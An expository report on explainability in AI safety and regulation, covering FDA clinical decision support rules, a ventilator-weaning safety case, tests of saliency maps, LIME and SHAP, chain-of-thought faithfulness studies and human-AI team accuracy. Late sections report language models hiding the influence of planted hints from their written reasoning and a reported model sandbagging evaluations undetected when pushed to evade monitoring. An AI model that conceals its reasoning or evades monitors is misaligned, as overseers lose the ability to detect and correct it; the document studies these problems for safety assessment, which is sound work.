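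The EU comes closest to requiring explanations for trading, through RTS 6 rather than the AI Act, which does not currently classify AI-based trading as high-risk. RTS 6 requires a firm's compliance staff to have at least a general understanding of how its algorithms work. In a non-binding briefing, ESMA concludes from this that the algorithms "should be explainable" and that firms must be able to explain how AI affects their decisions. This conclusion seems to go further than the rule, since a compliance officer could have a general understanding of a neural network's data, purpose and limits without being able to say why it sold a particular share.

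## Clinical software in the United States: a law that turns on explanation

US law on medical software gives explanation a more direct role than the trading rules do. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that advises doctors and nurses can be exempt from regulation as a medical device only if they can independently review the basis for its advice. Software that fails this condition can still be sold as a device, but the developer may first need clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). This is a legal form of special justification, since a developer who cannot show clinicians the reasons for the advice may have to give the regulator other evidence.

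### The four conditions

The guidance now in force, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), sets out the Act's conditions and the agency's interpretation of them. To be exempt, software must meet all four:

1. It must not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a pattern or signal from equipment that measures the body. A single blood glucose result is acceptable, but the readings of a continuous glucose monitor form a pattern.
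2. It must display, analyse or print medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It must support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition. The FDA accepts a list of options but not one specific diagnosis or instruction. Advice to patients does not qualify.
4. It must enable the professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that the developer does not intend them to rely primarily on the software.

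The first condition keeps AI that reads scans under regulation, however good its explanations are.

### One sepsis tool, with and without its basis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that can damage organs within hours. Suppose a hospital's software checks each patient's latest temperature, blood pressure and laboratory results, and alerts a nurse when it calculates a high risk of sepsis. One version displays only "High risk of sepsis". The other adds the readings behind the alert, any missing results, and a plain account of how the developer built the software, which patients' data the developer used, and how well the software performed in studies. The FDA recommends providing roughly what the second version adds to meet the fourth condition.

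Both versions meet the first two conditions, provided they use occasional readings and not an hourly series. Both fail the third because they give a single diagnosis. The version that gives no basis for its diagnosis also fails the fourth. The other version might pass the fourth on the wording of the Act alone, but the FDA considers a clinician unlikely to have time to review the basis when a decision is urgent. The agency's list of regulated devices includes a sepsis alarm.

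Showing the basis matters more when the decision can wait. Suppose the hospital also wants software that lists follow-up options for patients going home after sepsis:

| Condition | Alarm, no basis | Alarm with basis | Follow-up list, no basis | Follow-up list with basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. No images, signals or patterns | Met | Met | Met | Met |
| 2. Medical information | Met | Met | Met | Met |
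| 3. Recommends without directing | Not met | Not met | Met | Met |
| 4. Clinician can review the basis | Not met | Not met (too urgent) | Not met | Met |
| Medical device? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Two of the FDA's examples show how much a developer has to disclose. One tool suggests follow-up for patients with chronic lung disease, based on their age and daily steps. It is exempt because it compares each patient with similar people and points out days with missing data. Another tool suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, but it is a device because clinicians cannot find out which parts of the record it uses, how the cases were distributed across sites and ethnic groups, or which variables most influenced a recommendation.

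### How the FDA's reading changed

The FDA's previous guidance, from September 2022 and reproduced in Innolitics' *2017 FDA Guidance* (2022), treated any risk score for a specific disease as a specific output. Software that produced such a score therefore failed the third condition, whether or not it showed the basis for the score. The FDA reasoned that automation bias is more likely when people see one answer instead of several options. Software for urgent decisions also failed the third condition. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *FDA Finalizes Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, the agency had also dropped a 2019 proposal to regulate lower-risk software less strictly.

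The FDA replaced this guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued the new version on 29 January with a minor correction. Software that gives a single recommendation still fails the third condition, but the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Two FDA officials confirm in a presentation, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), that the agency still considers urgency, but now under the fourth condition.

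This makes explanation decisive in more cases. In 2022, a program that estimated a patient's long-term risk of heart disease was a device no matter how clearly it showed the basis for its estimate. Now the developer can avoid FDA review by showing that basis. The FDA also asks for less detail than before. The 2022 guidance recommended a summary of the "logic or methods" behind the advice, while the 2026 version recommends a summary of the "general approach", which could include the logic. The new version also recommends putting the most relevant information first to avoid overloading clinicians. That is sensible, since few doctors will read a long document about an algorithm, but asking for less detail gives developers more room to be vague.

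The law firm Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) points out that the boundary of "time-critical" is still unclear. Software that predicts a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours is too urgent for the exemption, while software that estimates the risk of death 90 days after a lung transplant is not. Developers whose software predicts complications within a week have to guess whether it is too urgent. Another firm's analysis, McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026), calls the new approach more hands-off. The FDA could reverse part of it without Congress, because software that gives a single recommendation is still legally a device even if the agency chooses not to enforce the rules.

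Further changes may follow. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), a response from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, describes a proposed framework that measures risk by how independently a device acts and how consequential a wrong output would be. Neither measure is about explanation, although a device arguably acts less independently if a clinician can check its output. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, proposed separate rules for AI that academic medical centres develop and use.

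### The case for the rule, and three objections

The rule focuses FDA review on software that clinicians cannot check for themselves. Suppose a program recommends penicillin and displays "Allergies: none recorded". The doctor can ask the patient about allergies and catch an error in the record that no test of the software would have revealed. The rule also discourages secrecy, since the FDA expects developers to describe the basis for the software's recommendations even if the software is proprietary. The agency also avoids having to review every program that matches a patient to a published guideline.

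One objection is that the reasons the software displays may not be the ones that produced its output. Suppose the sepsis software displays a fever and a high white cell count, but its score depends mainly on whether a doctor has already ordered a blood culture, a test for infection in the blood. The nurse checks both readings, finds them correct and trusts the alert, even though it reflects little more than the doctor's existing suspicion. The FDA says developers may need to test whether clinicians can use the information, but it does not recommend testing whether the displayed reasons are the ones that determine the score.

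Clinicians may also not review the basis for a recommendation. The fourth condition depends on whether the developer intends the software to make that review possible, not on whether clinicians do it. A doctor who receives 40 recommendations in a shift and needs three minutes to review each one would spend two hours on review. The FDA is concerned about automation bias mainly in urgent decisions, but a doctor with a full clinic may have just as little time for routine ones.

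The third objection is that the rule can favour a worse tool. Suppose a reviewable program gives bad advice to 60 patients in every 1,000, and an opaque one to 30. The reviewable program can go on sale without FDA review, but clinicians would have to catch half of its mistakes to make it as safe as the opaque one. If they caught a fifth, 48 patients would still get bad advice. Nobody knows either program's error rate until someone has tested it. A defender of the rule can reply that FDA review is a way of making sure the opaque program is tested, but no regulator has to check the reviewable program's validation studies before it goes on sale. The FDA recommends that its developer describe the results. Anyone persuaded by London's defence of opaque but well-tested medicine would want trials of both.

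Even if these objections are right, clinicians may still benefit from seeing the basis for a recommendation. The objections are stronger against letting this disclosure replace a regulator's review than against requiring it as part of the evidence.

### Explanations as evidence: weaning patients from ventilators

Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, use explanations in this second way. Like the ventilator networks that McDermid and colleagues compared, their software predicts whether a patient will be ready to breathe unaided within the hour. Doctors who remove the breathing tube too early may have to put it back urgently, while waiting too long raises the patient's risk of pneumonia. Because the prediction is so urgent, the FDA would probably treat the software as a device whatever it displayed.

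The researchers compared six kinds of model using AUC, a standard measure of the probability that a model correctly ranks a randomly chosen pair of patients, one ready and one not. Guessing scores 0.5. A convolutional neural network scored 0.923, well above the best interpretable model, a logistic regression, at 0.827. Two other opaque models scored lower than the logistic regression. A simpler neural network scored 0.784, and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, scored 0.748. The researchers chose the convolutional network and examined it with three explanation methods.

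The first method helped them decide which patients to train it on. Some patients in the data had needed the tube again within 48 hours, possibly because doctors had removed it too early. The researchers trained one network with these patients and one without, then picked a test patient about whom the networks disagreed. This patient needed to stay on the ventilator, but the network trained with the failed cases predicted otherwise. To find out which training patients were responsible, the researchers estimated the influence of each one, z, on the error for the test patient:

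influence of z = −∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the network's error on a patient, and ∇L describes how that error changes as the weights change. H describes how the slope of the total training error changes with the weights. The formula estimates how the test patient's error would change if z counted slightly more in training, so the network doesn't have to be retrained once for every patient. A positive result means z made the prediction worse.

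Three of the 15 most harmful training patients were failed cases, and the most influential failed cases did more harm than good. Jia and colleagues therefore left the failed cases out. The decision is medically reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak. The evidence comes from one test patient, and three out of 15 would be no more than expected if a fifth of the training patients were failed cases.

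The second method, DeepLIFT, ranked the network's inputs by importance, averaged over all patients. The top five were the patient's level of sedation, the oxygen concentration supplied, the ventilator's mode and two airway pressures. Clinicians and published weaning checklists supported this ranking. But staff choose the ventilator's mode, and may change it when they already think a patient is improving. The network's output could therefore partly reflect the staff's judgement, much as the sepsis software's output reflected the doctor's suspicion, and the network might do worse in a hospital where staff have different habits.

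The third method generated counterfactuals to test how easily a prediction could change. The network gave a 78-year-old woman a score of 0.93, and any score above 0.5 means staying on the ventilator. The researchers generated three altered versions of her record that reversed the prediction, each changing at least five of the 25 inputs. Jia and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness for this patient, but acknowledge that one patient is not enough. The search also doesn't prove that changing only four inputs couldn't reverse the prediction, whereas Reluplex could prove such statements about the collision-avoidance networks.

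### Where the explanations enter the safety argument

Jia and colleagues set out their safety case as a tree. The claim at the top is that the model meets its safety requirement, "prediction of readiness for extubation is timely", where extubation means removing the tube. The main claims beneath it, and the evidence for them, are:

| Claim | Evidence | Explanation method used? |
| --- | --- | --- |
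| The data are suitable | Not developed in the paper | No |
| The choice of model weighed performance against explainability | Comparison of six models | No |
| Training reflects the safety requirement | Influence of the failed cases; more evidence needed | Yes |
| The software is correctly built and gives repeatable results | Not developed in the paper | No |
| The model performs well | Comparison of six models | No |
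| The model is robust | Counterfactuals for one patient; more patients needed | Yes |
| Predictions rest on clinically relevant factors | Ranking of inputs, checked against the literature and by clinicians | Yes |

The explanations are the main support for three claims in the argument, but the argument also needs other evidence. The explanations don't show whether the program contains ordinary coding errors, for which Jia and colleagues recommend conventional software checks. They show what the model does but not whether it is right, so clinicians still have to judge whether the ranking makes medical sense. As in banking, there are no agreed measures for judging the explanations themselves. Jia and colleagues conclude that the methods are valuable but "not sufficient in themselves", and that clinical trials would often be needed before hospitals used such a model.

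The performance evidence is also incomplete. AUC measures how well the model ranks patients, but a hospital would need to know how many patients would come off the ventilator too early at the threshold in use. The explanations go out of date too, and Jia and colleagues say developers should regenerate them whenever they update the model.

### A reusable argument for "interpretable enough"

Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, offer a template for a narrower claim: that a given model is sufficiently interpretable in its intended context. A developer fills in the model, the type of interpretability and the context, then argues three points:

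- **Method:** the explanation is of the right type and faithful enough to how the model works.
- **Context:** it reaches the right audience, at the right time and in the right setting.
- **Format:** the audience can understand it.

Ward and Habli's example is a DeepMind system for diagnosing eye disease. One neural network turns a scan of the retina into a map of its tissues, and a second uses the map to suggest a diagnosis and how urgently to refer the patient. Clinicians can inspect the map alongside the diagnosis, in a form they already use. Nobody has explained either network, but they consider the system's overall logic transparent. The map is a faithful intermediate step because the second network works from it. Clinicians can spot errors in the map, but if the map is right and the diagnosis is wrong, the system doesn't explain why.

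The template does not define "enough", so developers and regulators still have to decide what it means for each use. Ward and Habli also warn that an explanation can closely match a model's outputs and still mislead, partly because it may not capture causes.

On its fourth condition, the FDA covers the audience, the time available and the format in some detail, but it has no equivalent of the template's requirement that the explanation be faithful.

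## Experiments on whether explanations are accurate and useful

Researchers can test whether an explanation is faithful without a list of correct explanations to compare it with. They can change a network and see whether the explanation changes, build a model whose basis for decisions they already know, or plant a clue in a question and see whether a language model's written reasoning mentions it. Popular methods have failed each of these tests. Other experiments measure whether explanations help people use automated advice. In several of them, explanations made people more willing to accept the advice, even when it was wrong.

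### Randomising a network's weights

A saliency map is a feature attribution that highlights the pixels in an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's output. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested several methods for producing these maps by checking how the maps changed when a network's learned weights were replaced with random numbers. Suppose a model's score is 5 times the brightness of one pixel plus 1 times the brightness of another. A faithful explanation gives the first pixel more credit. If random weights of 2 and 7 replace the 5 and the 1, the explanation should give the second pixel more credit.

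The researchers randomized the weights of a large image-recognition network one layer at a time, from the output back to the input. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM hardly changed, even when every weight was random. GradCAM passed the test, as did the plain gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly.

The failing methods seem to have been tracing outlines. Their maps looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that finds outlines without a network or training data. Someone judging such a map by eye could easily accept it, because an outline of a bird looks like a good explanation of the answer "bird".

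Methods that multiply the gradient by the pixel's value still showed the bird after the network's weights were randomised, but the pixels they marked as counting for or against the answer no longer bore any relation to those in the original map. Adebayo and colleagues note that DeepLIFT is equivalent to this kind of method for some simple networks. Clinicians agreed with DeepLIFT's ranking of the inputs to Jia and colleagues' ventilator network, but their agreement shows only that the ranking is plausible. Running DeepLIFT on a copy of the network with random weights would have been a better test of whether DeepLIFT was faithful to the network.

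The results of this test depend on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated it with images that each contained two objects, only one of which determined the right answer. On these images, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the relevant object and passed. A method that fails on one task may therefore still be useful on another. Passing is also weak evidence of accuracy, because a map can change when the weights change and still be wrong both times.

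### A biased model that looks harmless

LIME and SHAP test a model on altered inputs, many of which look unlike any real case, such as a 19-year-old defendant with 25 years of criminal history. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, exploited this by building a classifier from three parts:

1. A biased model decided purely on race or, for loans, purely on gender.
2. A harmless model decided on something unrelated to race or gender.
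3. A detector distinguished real records from altered ones. It sent the real records to the biased model and the altered ones to the harmless model.

Real people therefore got biased decisions, while LIME and SHAP mostly measured the harmless model. The table shows how often the attack moved the credit from race or gender to the harmless feature:

| Data | LIME | SHAP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida | 100% | 84% |
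| Crime in 1,994 US communities | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 German loan applicants | 91% | 85% |

The attack on SHAP was less successful than these figures suggest. On real records, the version built to fool LIME always made the same decisions as the biased model, but the version built to fool SHAP did so in only 75% to 91% of cases, because hiding its bias required acting on that bias less often.

Nobody would build such a classifier by accident, so the experiment doesn't show how often LIME and SHAP mislead honest developers. The result matters when a regulator relies on explanations to check a developer who has something to hide. Comparing decisions across racial groups would have exposed this classifier immediately, because it rated nearly all African American defendants as high risk and nearly all others as low risk.

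### Planting a hint in a question

Language models can produce an explanation in plain English, and researchers have a simple way of testing it:

1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and note its answer.
2. They ask again, adding a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a professor favours B.
3. If the model switches to B, the hint probably influenced it.
4. They check whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

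If the model switches its answer 100 times and its reasoning acknowledges the hint in 25 of those cases, it scores 25%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 25% in a 2025 study by Anthropic, the company that makes it, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 scored 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), which summarises these results, adds that the unfaithful explanations tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so detail is not evidence that an explanation is faithful.

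Young then tested 12 open-weight (publicly downloadable) models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. Scores ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and a model's family and training predicted its score better than its size did. Models were least likely to acknowledge a hint that they had given the same answer earlier, doing so 35.5% of the time.

Young also cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If that pattern is general, it is a problem for safety work, because the shortcuts models learn in practice are usually helpful. For example, a doctor's order for a blood culture is a good clue that a patient has sepsis.

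These percentages depend heavily on how researchers score the text. Young (2026) applied three scoring methods to the same 10,276 pieces of reasoning, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. Young concluded that faithfulness is not an objective property of a model. A safety case that quotes a single score should therefore name the scoring method, and small differences between studies mean little.

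It also matters which text people read. Many models write out their reasoning before composing a separate answer for the user. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched both texts for words related to the hint in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading one:

| Where the hint appeared | Share of cases |
| --- | --- |
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
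| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

A user who saw only the answer would have missed the hint in about two-thirds of cases, though an investigator with access to the reasoning would have found some trace of it in most of those cases. Keyword search is crude, however, because a model might use the word "professor" without attributing its answer to the professor, or describe the hint in words the search did not include.

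Models also give unfaithful explanations for ordinary questions that contain no artificial hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models giving the same answer to a question and its reverse, and justifying it differently each time. For example, a model might answer yes to both "Is river A longer than river B?" and "Is river B longer than river A?" Models trained to reason at length did this less often, but they still did it.

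*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) measured how often a model's answer depended on a given step of its written reasoning. For general-purpose models, steps were necessary less than 18% of the time. For o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason, the figure was 74% to 88% on five of six tasks, but 24% on medical questions. An unnecessary step can still be true. A model that can do a sum in one go may write out the working anyway, so the working is not a reliable record of how the model got the answer.

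### What OpenAI reports about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, found that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately perform badly in evaluations without the monitors noticing.

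OpenAI stresses that these findings come mostly from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It also found that GPT-6 Astra behaved better overall, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But if some of those flags depended on reading the model's reasoning, the number could have fallen partly because misbehaviour had become harder to spot. OpenAI found no sign of messages concealed in ordinary-looking text, and thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. That seems plausible, because a model that has to write down its working to solve a hard problem can leave less out.

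Monitoring a model's written reasoning can be useful even when that reasoning is not fully faithful. If a model writes that it intends to bypass a safety check, engineers can act on that sentence whether or not the rest of the text is accurate. But they can't conclude much if the model writes no such sentence.

### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

Even a perfectly faithful explanation may not help the person who reads it. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which a total of 3,800 online workers estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a model. The model was a formula that added a fixed amount for each feature of a flat, such as $350,000 for every bathroom. Some participants saw the formula and others saw only its estimate, and the formula used either two features or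 eight. Everyone saw the same flats and the same estimates, so any difference in their answers came from how the researchers presented the model.

People who saw the model's two-feature formula were better at predicting its estimates, but they did not follow those estimates more closely on ordinary flats, though doing so would have made them more accurate. The last flat, with one bedroom and three bathrooms, was included to test whether people would catch a bad estimate. The model added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, which made its estimate far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not, and the researchers found the same result when they repeated the experiment with prices a tenth as high.

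The researchers suspected that the formula had distracted people from the flat itself. When they told some participants in the fourth experiment that the flat was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. In the third experiment, participants made their own estimates before they saw the model, and those who saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than their counterparts in the first two experiments. Warning people about an unusual case, or requiring them to form their own view first, may therefore help them catch more errors than explaining how the model works.

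The experiment is only a weak argument against Rudin, who recommends interpretable models like this formula. An engineer with a week to study it could notice that it adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms the flat has, and predict the mistake before anyone used the formula. The result is more troubling for rules like the FDA's, which rely on a busy clinician to review the basis for a recommendation.

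Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, studied tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so that each had a good chance of correcting the other. They asked 1,626 online workers to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the US law school admission test. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which highlighted influential words in the reviews or gave a short argument for the answer to a logic question.

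On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time. With an explanation added, accuracy was 88%, a difference chance could easily produce. The explanation raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. The pattern was the same on the logic questions.

The book reviews are the best evidence in this experiment that explanations can help people catch mistakes. When the AI was wrong about a review, explaining its answer improved people's accuracy by 5% compared with showing only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people found these mistakes easy to spot and so learned to rely on the AI less. The result is based on only eight mistakes in 50 reviews.

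Participants' opinions of an explanation were a poor guide to its value. In one version, an expert picked out a passage supporting the AI's answer and, when the AI was unsure, another supporting the opposite answer. On the beer reviews, 70% of participants who saw these explanations found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence, but the first group was not significantly more accurate. A developer who cites user satisfaction as evidence of safety may therefore not be measuring safety.

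### Why better average accuracy can hide more missed errors

Suppose a person chooses between two options after seeing the AI's answer. Without an explanation, the person accepts 80% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. With an explanation, these figures rise to 90% and 70%. Over 1,000 decisions, the results depend on how good the AI is:

| AI's accuracy | Explanation shown? | Correct decisions | AI mistakes accepted |
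| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | No | 785 | 25 |
| 95% | Yes | 870 | 35 |
| 60% | No | 680 | 200 |
| 60% | Yes | 660 | 280 |

With the better AI, the explanation considerably improves the person's average accuracy, but the person also lets ten more mistakes through. A hospital might welcome that trade-off for minor decisions. An air force that relies on an officer to stop mistaken strikes would not, because the officer would miss more of them.

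The table also shows why a study can find that explanations help even though people would do better to leave the decision to the AI. With the better AI, the person makes 870 correct decisions, but the AI alone would make 950. Bansal and colleagues list eight earlier studies of explanations in which the AI alone outperformed people using it. In one, people alone detected fake reviews with 51.1% accuracy and people with the AI's help reached 74.6%, while the AI alone reached 87.0%.

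### The pooled evidence

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. It measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two averages as a multiple of the typical spread between individuals. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Whether the AI explained its answers made no significant difference to either comparison.

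Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered much more. In one experiment, people identified birds with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate and the AI 73%, and together they reached only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, a human check is weakest on the tasks where the AI most outperforms people.

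In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and combine 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. As in their earlier analysis, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). This time, people gained more from AI when it explained its answers (p = 0.002).

This is the strongest statistical evidence that explanations help, but Vaccaro and colleagues describe this part of their analysis as exploratory, and the studies with explanations may have differed from the others in many ways. The gain is also measured against people working alone, so it could arise just because explanations persuade people to accept more answers from an AI that is usually right, even if they don't help people catch more of its mistakes.

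Neither of the two large online experiments resembles an emergency. Participants spent about 17 seconds on a review and a minute on a logic question, and nobody's life depended on the answer. Trained professionals may use explanations better because they can recognize a good reason. The 2026 analysis gives this idea some support, since online workers gained less from AI than other participants did, but the 2024 analysis found no significant difference. Professionals may also have less time to read explanations. The dispatchers in the Copenhagen trial were trained staff under real pressure, but none of them received explained alerts. To learn whether explanations help pilots, soldiers and air traffic controllers, a developer would need to run a trial with those users working at their normal speed.

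### What makes an explanation useful

An explanation is most likely to help someone catch a mistake when checking it is quicker than redoing the task. Suppose a program reports that 8,633 is not prime because it equals 89 × 97. Finding those factors by hand could take many minutes, but multiplying them takes less than one and will reveal any error.

Most explanations in the experiments did not let people check the AI's answer without doing the whole task themselves. A highlighted sentence in a beer review may be positive, but the reader has to read the rest to find out whether the reviewer changed their mind. For the logic questions, an expert had written an argument for each option, including the wrong ones, so participants had to work through the logic to tell a good argument from a bad one. People who lack the time to do that can only accept the answer or ignore it.

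Some of the systems described earlier provide explanations that people can check quickly. A shadow price lets a grid operator work out, with a one-line calculation, how much money a plan could be wasting. When Reluplex finds that a collision-avoidance network breaks a rule, it produces an input that triggers the violation, and an engineer can run the network on that input to confirm the fault.

An explanation that lets someone check an answer does not have to be faithful to how the system found it. Multiplying 89 by 97 proves that 8,633 is not prime, even if the program guessed those factors or copied them from a website. Faithfulness matters when people want to draw conclusions about the system itself, such as whether it will handle the next number correctly. A developer should therefore decide whether an explanation is meant to help someone check one answer or to support a claim about the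 whole system, because the two purposes require different tests.

### Citing explanations in a safety case

Explanations are better at revealing faults than at ruling them out. If a saliency map highlights pipes on a lorry's roof, engineers can edit the pipes out of the image to check whether a weapon's network is responding to them, without having to trust the map. If the map highlights nothing suspicious, the network may still have the fault, because the method may be tracing outlines in the image or missing the feature that matters.

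A developer who wants to cite an explanation that reveals no faults as evidence should first show that the explanation method can find faults in that type of network. Engineers could train 20 copies of the network, each with a different planted flaw, such as reliance on a small mark added to every training picture of a launcher, and count how many flaws the method reveals. If it finds 18, then finding none in the real network is some evidence that the network is free of such flaws. The detection rate may still be too optimistic, because planted flaws are often simpler than the ones that networks pick up by themselves.

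When a safety case relies on a person to catch the system's mistakes, the developer needs to measure how many mistakes get past that person. Average accuracy and trust scores don't measure this. By the 3/n rule, if operators in a trial catch all of 300 mistakes, the developer can claim that they miss at most 1%. But a system that is wrong once in 1,000 decisions would take 300,000 decisions to produce 300 mistakes. Researchers can shorten the trial by adding artificial mistakes, but operators who see a mistake every few minutes will probably be more alert than those who see one a month.

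The developer also cannot multiply the two rates and claim that only one decision in 100,000 goes wrong, because the system and the person may fail on the same cases, just as a controller and its guard may. A persuasive explanation can also make the person more likely to repeat the system's mistake.

If a safety case relies on monitors reading a language model's written reasoning, the monitoring needs new tests whenever the model changes. OpenAI's results show that a new model can behave better than the last one and still be harder to monitor. The tests should include some in which the model tries to evade the monitors.
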